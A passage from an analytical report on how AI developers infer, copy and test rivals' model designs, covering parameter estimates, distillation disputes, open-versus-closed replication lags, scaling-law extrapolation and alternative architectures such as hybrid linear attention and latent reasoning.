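The two methods give very different pictures of the same models:

| Model | Nikolić's minimum | Li's estimate (90% range) |
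|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 0.8 trillion (0.2 to 2.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) |

Nikolić's figures are minimums, so they don't contradict Li's. But Li ranks GPT-4.1 as larger than both Claude models, while Nikolić found far stronger signs of large size in the Claude models. A competitor that relied on either method could misjudge which company had built the bigger model.

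Li also found that open models released between 2023 and 2026 did not get better at recalling obscure facts for a given number of parameters. Recall is therefore a fairly steady measure of size across changes of design, but a rival would need other evidence to tell whether a design is better. If a new model scored much higher on reasoning tests but recalled no more facts than its predecessor, an algorithmic insight would be a likely explanation. Similarly, a model that ran like a large one but recalled facts like a small one might be looped. But running every layer twice would change that comparison by a factor of two at most, and Li's estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. This imprecision may help explain why Astra's loop became known through a journalist's sources and not through measurement.

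Shared mistakes may be more useful to a competitor than a model's size. If two models give the same wrong answer about an obscure person, they probably share parameters or training. Li used this to compare successive versions of closed models and concluded that OpenAI had substantially retrained the model for each release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, rather than just adjusting the previous one. A rival could use this test to estimate how often a company completes a major training run. Benjamin and Lawrence did not examine this part of Li's work, and OpenAI hasn't published the training histories that would confirm Li's conclusion.

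### Open-weight models

Competitors don't need this guesswork for open-weight models, whose files show the architecture. That is how Pope could give V3's active and total parameters. DeepSeek has also published a form of sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. When Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked whether everyone used sparse attention, Pope replied that it was "hard to know what the labs are using". Pope designs chips to run these models, so his answer suggests that few people can tell from outside.

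Methods for estimating closed models also depend on open ones. Nikolić and Li both calibrated their methods on open models of known size, and Ellis and colleagues tested theirs on such models. The estimates therefore become less trustworthy as a closed model differs more from the open ones. They are least trustworthy for a radically new architecture, which a worried competitor would most want to detect.

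### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, which copies what the teacher can do without revealing how the teacher works. According to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), the large companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

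A model trained on a rival's answers keeps its own architecture. DeepSeek's researchers trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from their reasoning model R1. The Qwen models became much better at reasoning, but they did not become mixtures of experts like R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 got 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, while the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. A competitor can learn something about a rival's training data from its model's answers, since the rival may have trained the model on similar material, but very little about the model's layers or attention.

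In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese companies, and all three American companies said that it broke their terms of service. Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese developers were distilling American models. Anthropic's exact numbers are weaker evidence, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and decided which exchanges counted as distillation, using records that only it can see.

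The benefit to the three companies is harder to estimate than the number of exchanges. Epoch AI calculated that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. It guessed that distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs by several times, but probably not by the factor of ten that roughly separated the Chinese companies from their rivals. The savings vary by task and were much larger on a set of mathematics problems than on the science questions. A distilled model may also do well on popular tests without being as good in general, which distorts comparisons of how far behind a company is. It still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and a developer can't distil a model that its rival keeps private.

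Toner told the senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. It can speed up or replace some stages of development, but nobody can use it to steal a whole model. Chinese researchers also make real advances of their own, and Chinese companies can gain from hacking and insiders. Toner added that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes. Much of the press coverage is less cautious. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from June 2026, described distillation as a cheap shortcut to years of expensive research. Yet the same article reported that one ranking put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5. Zhipu was not among the three companies Anthropic named. It may have distilled other models, but its progress fits Toner's view at least as well as it fits the Axios account.

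The accusations led American rivals to share some information. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were exchanging information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Each company sees only the traffic to its own models, so pooling what they notice could expose a campaign that looks minor to any one of them. Toner had heard in private conversations that company lawyers were advising the companies to limit this cooperation in case it broke antitrust law, and asked the Justice Department to state clearly what cooperation is allowed.

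## How long a technical lead lasts: insiders' estimates and measured delays

Hiring, gossip, distillation and published papers all shorten the time that a developer has an idea to itself. Guesses about the length of that time, from people who work in or near the leading companies, range from a couple of months to several years. Researchers have measured how long one group of models takes to reach another group's test scores. Most recent results fall between three and ten months, but those delays depend on more than how fast ideas spread.

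### What insiders think

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the value of inside knowledge. He imagined choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI, with access to all its private information, and a crystal ball showing what he would know as an outsider some months from now. He would be indifferent if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The company employees he asked gave a similar median figure. Shlegeris isn't very sure of his estimate. He also talks to company researchers all the time, and some of them let slip what sound like important secrets, so someone with fewer friends in the industry would learn more from the job than he would.

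The guess covers information that helps make AI safe, and Shlegeris thinks architecture and algorithms have been the least important part of it, behind safety training methods and the abilities of unreleased models. He doubts that the companies have many technical secrets, because open-weight models aren't far behind despite having less compute and worse data. He also thinks that no publicly known change of architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, has been important for understanding how AI might turn against its makers' intentions. But a trick that halves the cost of training would be very valuable to a rival even if it had no bearing on safety, so the 2.5-month guess may understate what a company could learn from a rival's files.

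Shlegeris lists three exceptions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them in 2022. OpenAI probably learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself bring enormous gains. OpenAI was also secretive at first about reinforcement learning with a chain of thought, the method behind o1.

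He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about that method. If so, it misjudged them badly, even though some frontier developers follow rumours closely. (Shlegeris says he often gets his best gossip about one company from friends at another.) Most employees of American companies also didn't expect DeepSeek's V3 to be as good as it was.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. Companies had previously published most of their methods, so anyone with enough money could build a fairly good model. Now that the leaders had stopped publishing, he expected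 them to pull away from each other and from open models, provided they could keep their methods secret.

At Aschenbrenner's rate, a lead in algorithms converts into compute as follows:

| Length of lead | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 10 months | 2.6 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

His prediction therefore requires a lead of at least two years, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if nothing leaked. Recent gaps between released models are much shorter. That doesn't refute him, because he also thought security was terrible and key breakthroughs would reach China within one to two years. The short gaps could mean secrets leaked or other companies found the same ideas. The conversion also leaves out sudden gains such as reasoning, which he counted separately.

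Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected, because only a few dozen people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. Anthropic was already restricting access in this way by August 2023, when Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company told staff about a compute multiplier only if they needed to know. This meant that very few people could leak every multiplier, although many could still leak one. Anthropic had about 150 employees then and had introduced the rules only in the previous few months. Amodei added that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knew every secret would certainly have a leaker and a spy.

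In March 2025 Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Even an efficiency multiplier of 1.2, which Amodei considers routine, would save about $167 million on a billion-dollar training run. He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the value of such secrets. His remarks are good evidence that Anthropic considers its multipliers worth protecting, but he didn't say how long any of them had stayed secret.

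### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Researchers often use open-weight models to measure how far followers are behind, because closed models have led for most of the past few years and anyone can test both kinds. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it measured how long open-weight models had taken to match each score that closed models had reached since 2023, and found an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3. An open model counted as matching a closed one if any remaining gap was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored one point lower. At the other extreme, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

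In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different calculation. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which that model would have been level with the leader. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average gap was four months. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap would have been six months. Because the choice of rule changes the result by two months, the one-month rise from the earlier study's three months is poor evidence that followers fell further behind.

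A comparison of 17 separate benchmarks, also from 2026, gave longer delays. It set a series of target scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model reached each target to when the first open-weight model did. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. In both groups the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

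Developers of open models probably tune their systems for public tests more than developers of closed models do, which would make the results of private tests more realistic. But the delay measured on private tests may be too long. People who run these tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the questions stay secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Benchmark organisers also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a target score early by luck.

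| What the measurement compares | Delay |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, 2023 to October 2025, near-ties count | 3.5 months |
| Epoch's index, January to May 2026, near-ties count | 4 months |
| The same, if the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch's index of cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

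The last row comes from Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, which also reports a gap of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, objects that Epoch tests programming with a simple setup and a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work inside tools such as Claude Code. A model could therefore be better in normal use than its score suggests.

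The research firm SemiAnalysis reached a conclusion more favourable to the followers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and concludes that the time open models take to match the first closed model of an era halves with each era. OpenAI's o1 began the reasoning era, and an open model matched it after 8.5 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

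Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the result depends on which model the delay is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5, and found that open models took six months to match it. The first model of an era is also easier to match than its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era, so a follower can match the first model sooner and still be well behind the latest one. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

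### Why a gap in ability is not a replication lag

A replication lag is the time between when one developer first uses or releases an advance and when a rival matches it. This lag can be much shorter than the time the rival takes to catch up in ability. A follower may understand a leader's method perfectly and still build a weaker model because it has fewer chips.

A company that relies on distillation may be further behind in algorithms than its benchmark results suggest. Shlegeris makes this point about open-weight models, and it weakens his own argument that those models' good results show the leaders have few secrets.

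The gap between release dates can also understate a lead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 a little over seven months (218 days) after finishing its training. Suppose a rival finishes training an equally good model three months after such a launch and releases it a month later. The release dates are four months apart, but the rival completed its model about ten months after the leader did. For most of that time, only the leader's staff and their confidants knew that a model this good was possible.

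Open-weight developers aren't the leaders' closest rivals. To see how quickly any competitor overtakes the best model, Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that reached the top after it, up to June 2026, stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

A company can stay in first place for longer than seven weeks, because the next model at the top may also be its own. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI's full o1 replaced it after 96 days. The full o1 led for another 98 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, so OpenAI was first for 194 days in total. Epoch also counted any higher score as a change of leader, and some of the differences were within the margin of error.

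### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a large advance spreading between language-model developers. In late November 2023, news reports described an internal OpenAI project called Q* that had made progress in mathematics. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's full chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025.

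On some benchmarks, R1 reached the same target scores as o1-preview straight away. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, it was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an update on 28 May 2025. The lag therefore depends on both the starting and the finishing point:

| Starting point | To R1 | To the updated R1 |
|---|---|---|
| First press reports of Q* | 14 months | 18 months |
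| Release of o1-preview | 4.3 months | 8.5 months |

The 14- and 18-month figures depend on Shlegeris's assumption that Q* was an early form of o1. Outsiders don't know how much of the final method OpenAI had in November 2023, but Shlegeris still counts o1 as an advance that OpenAI kept secret for ten months. Counting from o1's release, DeepSeek was much faster than the rivals in Mansfield's survey, who took about a year to learn how a new product worked.

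Competitors had other clues during those ten months. Cloutier and colleagues mention an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI that plays poker. By the middle of 2024, every major developer was publishing research on giving models more computation before they answer. Yet the rush of competing reasoning models came only after o1 was on sale. The release probably persuaded managers where the rumours had not, because it showed how large the gain was. Some rivals may also have been close to having their own reasoning models, in which case o1 affected when they released them more than what they built.

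Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs* for Epoch AI, heard that Anthropic had replicated reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If Ho's information is right, the release date overstates Anthropic's replication lag more than tenfold. The claim is hearsay, but it fits what Cohen and Levinthal would expect of a company whose researchers already worked on closely related problems.

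DeepSeek also seems to have needed much less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. The o1 figure is speculative because OpenAI hasn't published one and Epoch had to assume which model o1 was built on.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

The o1 case is weak evidence of how long it takes to copy an architecture, because a reasoning model can still be an ordinary transformer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a better test. At the end of November 2020, it won a contest for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, but DeepMind did not publish the system's full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2.

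The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives and learned to produce the finished structure in a single system. They didn't know the specific architecture, the formulas that scored errors during training or DeepMind's other training innovations. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

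A short description was thus enough for a capable team to close most of the gap with DeepMind in seven months. The remaining ten points may have come partly from DeepMind's extra compute and partly from the details it was still keeping secret. Nobody found out how long rivals would have needed to work out those details, because DeepMind then published them. Few academic groups could do the same with a current language model. R1 took nearly 3,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, and that was little by the standards of frontier models.

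### Copying with a tenth of the compute

A company that copies quickly may still stay behind if it has much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that copying probably can't make up for such a difference. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. But leading developers also learn from their followers, and if both sides adopt every good idea, the difference in compute remains.

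Even a follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day it was released might need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. In practice, the follower also has to find out which parts of the design matter. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and Epoch takes this as a sign that copying doesn't spare them the cost of research. Some of those experiments are surely for their own ideas, so the comparison doesn't show how much copying saves them. At Aschenbrenner's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need algorithms two years ahead of the leader's to catch up.

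Ho doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to overcome the difference, and names reasoning as a possible example. But OpenAI, which made that breakthrough, had plenty of compute. If a smaller company found a comparable one, the leaders could copy it too and apply it with more chips. So a rich developer that was slow to notice a rival's new design would usually fall behind by months. The delay would be longer if the rival kept the design secret and was as well equipped as the leader.

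### What changes if AI speeds up research

Shlegeris expects the advantage of working inside a company to shrink at first, because competition forces developers to release models soon after finishing them. He thinks it could grow sharply if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company would have less reason to release its best models, and outsiders might stop hearing the gossip they rely on. Developers also increasingly sell finished tools, such as programming agents, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access does. Epoch AI expects leading companies to benefit most from AI systems that do research, because those companies can run more copies of better models. In April 2026, Ho described this effect as perhaps noticeable and expected it to become much larger within a few years.

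Faster research would also make each month of a lead more valuable. If algorithms improved four times as fast as Aschenbrenner estimated, a 2.5-month lead would contain ten months of progress at the old rate and be worth 2.6 times the compute, up from 1.3. At nearly ten times the old rate, the same 2.5-month lead would be worth a tenfold larger cluster, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Rivals with good AI researchers of their own would also copy faster, which might shorten the lead.

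## Controlled experiments: whether a new design holds up at scale

To find out whether a rival's new design works, developers usually test it on small models and use the results to predict how it would perform at full size.

### Small runs and long extrapolations

Engineers rebuild the idea in their own code and train it alongside their current design on the same data. They repeat this at several sizes and measure each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. As compute C increases, loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

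L(C) = E + A / C^α

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. A sets how high the rest of the loss starts, and α sets how quickly it falls. On logarithmic axes, the rest of the loss forms a straight line. The engineers fit one line to each design and extend both lines to the model size they want to build.

If the lines are parallel, the new design has a constant gain, such as needing half the compute of the old one at every size. If the slopes differ, the gain changes with scale, in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new). For example, three new designs might each have a twofold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. With each tenfold increase in compute, the first design's gain stays the same, the second's grows by 50%, and the third's shrinks by 20%.

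| Compute (FLOP) | Constant gain | Growing gain | Shrinking gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10²² | 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 23 | 0.5 |

A number below 1 means the new design is worse than the old one. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the design with the growing gain is 23 times as efficient as the original, while the one with the shrinking gain needs almost twice the original's compute. An engineer who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have ranked the three designs in reverse order.

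These numbers come from slight differences in slope. If α is 0.050 for the old design, it is about 0.061 for a new design whose gain grows and 0.046 for one whose gain shrinks. Small measurement errors can therefore change the projected gain a lot. If the gain grew by 40% at each step instead of 50%, it would reach 15 at 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 60% it would reach 34.

### Where past gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT used such experiments to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations, which change one component at a time and measure the effect. Most of the changes they tested, such as new ways of encoding word order, improved efficiency by a factor of less than two.

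The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs (the recurrent networks that came before transformers) with transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but a small model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. A developer that copies several of a rival's techniques can therefore expect a smaller improvement than their separate gains multiplied together.

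Most of the changes gave about the same gain at every size, but the gain from switching to transformers grew with scale. It was about eightfold when the researchers set an easy target for the loss and 29-fold when they set a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The combined gain was 3,360-fold, and the transformer accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale.

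That is a very long extrapolation, because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. When they varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together still accounted for most of the explained gain. The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, though, because engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very few have tried with LSTMs. The total is also smaller than the original estimate by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small improvements might explain.

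The transformer had a clear advantage even in the tiny models. A competitor who rebuilt it in 2017 could have seen that it was better, but not how much its advantage would grow.

### Ideas that failed when others rebuilt them

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one shared code base at Google, mostly at around 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The changes that did help tended to be minor, to add parameters, to slow the model down, or to come from the same code base. To check for mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Noam Shazeer, a co-author who has since moved to OpenAI, had proposed formulas that were among the few changes that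 helped without slowing the model.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested how model size affects the comparison between designs. They trained over 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, scored 66.2 on a set of language tasks, compared with 65.3 for the ordinary transformer. At the next size up, it scored 70.5 and the ordinary transformer scored 74.0. Performer, an early model with linear attention, improved its prediction score by 2.7% between two sizes, while the ordinary transformer improved by 8.4% over the same increase.

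Both teams also had trouble with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. With standard settings, Fedus and colleagues measured a loss of 2.40 for it and 2.18 for the ordinary transformer, and Tay and colleagues found it difficult to scale. Yet by 2026 OpenAI was reportedly repeating layers in GPT-6 Astra, and Moonshot was using linear attention in Kimi K3. The old results were fair assessments of the particular versions tested, but a company that had treated them as final would have stopped investigating those ideas too early.

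Newer proposals do little better when tested under the same conditions. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 changes (20 by their count, which includes the unmodified baseline) on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two beat the baseline by more than chance would explain, and the better of them raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points. With the other, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

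The Tencent experiments also showed that designs with similar losses can perform very differently on practical tasks. A variant called sigmoid attention had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but it scored 16 percentage points lower on those tasks.

### Mixing full and linear attention

The best-tested alternative to the standard transformer is a hybrid that replaces most of its attention layers with linear attention. Full attention stores a key and a value for each earlier token. Linear attention summarises them all in a table of fixed size, S, which the model updates at each token t and reads with a query:

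S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ
output = S_tᵀ q_t

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the table holds 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. An ordinary attention head of that size would store 256 million numbers for a text of a million tokens. With the table, computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while in ordinary attention it grows with the square of the length.

A small table can't hold everything, so new entries blur old ones and the model may lose an exact name or figure. The delta rule has reduced this problem by having the model look up what the table already returns for a key and write only the correction. Forget gates have also helped by letting old entries fade. Hybrid models also keep some full-attention layers to retrieve exact details.

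*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful public comparison at Moonshot, between two models with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, each run took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. One model used full attention, and the other, a hybrid, used linear attention in three layers out of four. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 47.2 for full attention. It also generated text up to six times as fast when the input was a million tokens long.

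The full report on *Kimi Linear* compares the hybrid with full attention at five model sizes. Both used settings tuned for full attention, which if anything should have put the hybrid at a disadvantage, but it still came out ahead. The hybrid also averaged 54.5 on eight long-input tests, against 52.2 for full attention, though it did slightly worse on three of them.

Moonshot found three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer to be the best ratio in small models, and Alibaba chose the same ratio for Qwen3-Next. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves for several ratios and found that seven to one worked well with large compute budgets. It used a different kind of linear layer, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the best ratio may well depend on scale.

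MiniMax had reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. Its head of pretraining, Haohai Sun, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a post based on the company's own failed attempts. MiniMax's small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, combining several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax then devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. But Sun didn't know whether the test would still predict performance in an even larger model, and MiniMax hadn't run that experiment.

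MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on its recent neighbours. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* says the company ended up with full attention in all 62 layers. Sun explains that the team had converted a model already trained with full attention. Its patterns for looking up earlier text had formed early in training and hardly changed afterwards. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about a sliding-window hybrid trained from scratch.

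MiniMax's publication of the failure affected other companies' plans. A researcher who blogs as tscholak at first worried about wasting compute on a dead end, because their team had bet heavily on hybrids. After reading more closely, the researcher decided that MiniMax's reasons strengthened the case for hybrids. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next series, M3, would replace full attention with a new form of sparse attention.

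Moonshot then used its hybrid in a model near the frontier. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and trails only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Moonshot tested. This shows that hybrids can work at that scale. Moonshot also reports a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over Kimi K2, but that figure combines the effects of the new attention, other design changes, better data and a new training recipe, so it doesn't show how much a rival would gain by copying the attention layers alone.

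A developer whose customers run agents on very long inputs has good reason to copy the hybrid, because the savings are largest on those inputs. So far, the hybrid looks like a valuable efficiency improvement that leaves the model's abilities much the same.

### State-space models and learned memory

State-space models also carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. In simplified form,

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

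where x_t represents the new token and h_t is the updated state. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, A_t and B_t depend on the token, so the model can retain a name and discard filler. According to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026), Mamba rivals transformers in language modelling while its cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Exact recall remains the weak point. *Kimi Linear* tested two-layer models on reversing strings of random tokens, looking up values and keeping track of lists. Mamba-2 failed all three tests, while Moonshot's linear attention, which uses the delta rule, did well. Results from such small models can't settle how a large Mamba would perform, but they explain why developers usually combine such layers with full attention. Work on the design continues, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) cites Mamba-3 and Olmo Hybrid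 among recent projects.

Learned memory extends the delta rule. Each correction to the table is a small step of gradient descent, the method developers use to train a network's weights. The same method can update a small neural network, so a model can use one as its memory instead of a table and train it while reading. Google researchers took this approach in Titans, whose memory changes most when the text is unexpected. A network can store more complicated relationships than a table can, but updating it takes extra computation for every passage. For a rival, the deciding evidence would be a comparison with a hybrid at equal compute and at several sizes.

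### Text diffusion

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A text-diffusion model starts with a block of blanks or random tokens and revises the whole block over several passes, filling in the positions it is most confident about first. It can use later words in a sentence when choosing earlier ones.

Suppose a diffusion model fills 1,000 positions in 50 passes. A conventional model would need 1,000 passes, so the diffusion model reads its parameters from memory a twentieth as often. But each pass recomputes all 1,000 positions, which without further shortcuts means 50,000 position updates instead of 1,000. The extra computation is worthwhile when a company serves one user on chips that spend most of their time reading memory, but much less so when the chips are already busy with a large batch of users.

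Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion version of Gemini in May 2025. Speed is easy to show in a demonstration, but competitors can't infer from it how quickly the model improves with training compute. A company could reasonably adopt diffusion for fast code editing and keep a conventional design for its best model.

### Reasoning without words

When a model writes out a chain of thought, it reduces thousands of internal numbers to one token at each step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information. Latent reasoning avoids this bottleneck by passing the internal numbers on directly. A looped transformer sends them through the same layers again, while other designs feed the model's final internal state back in as if it were the next token. Both approaches let the model think for longer without writing more, so people have less text to check.

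Training is harder because developers have plenty of written reasoning for models to imitate but no examples of good internal states. The evidence on whether the effort is worthwhile is still incomplete. Some of the improvement in Zhipu's looping trial, for instance, may have come from extra training compute.

Pathway, a company that wants to replace the transformer, advocates latent reasoning. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that putting thoughts into words is a poor way to reason and that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience. Pathway's Dragon Hatchling design imitates neurons whose connections strengthen as they learn. In August 2026 the company published results for BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter version, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. Live Science's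 *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the researchers' claim that BDH-CQ costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

The reported eleven-fold saving comes from comparing a small research model with a large general-purpose product. The OpenAI model can also write software and answer questions about law, and its users pay for that capacity even when they give it a puzzle. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles with the same compute, would be a much better control. Pathway would then need to repeat the comparison at larger sizes and on language before a frontier developer had reason to change its plans.

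### Companies founded to pursue other approaches

Other young companies have moved further from language models or have shown less evidence. Accelerated Understanding, founded by Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and engineer Benedikt Jenik, introduced a system for physics in August 2026. It uses neural operators, networks that learn how a whole field, such as the temperature across a chip, changes over space and time. The company says the system can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as leading language models, according to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. A temperature measurement carries much less meaning than a word, so a language-model developer can learn almost nothing from that ratio.

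Subquadratic is a more direct competitor. Its name refers to computation that grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reported the launch on 2 December. A low price for long inputs would fit an efficient form of attention, but it could also be a way to win customers. Rivals will want to see how well the model retrieves and combines details from the middle of long inputs, where earlier efficient designs struggled.

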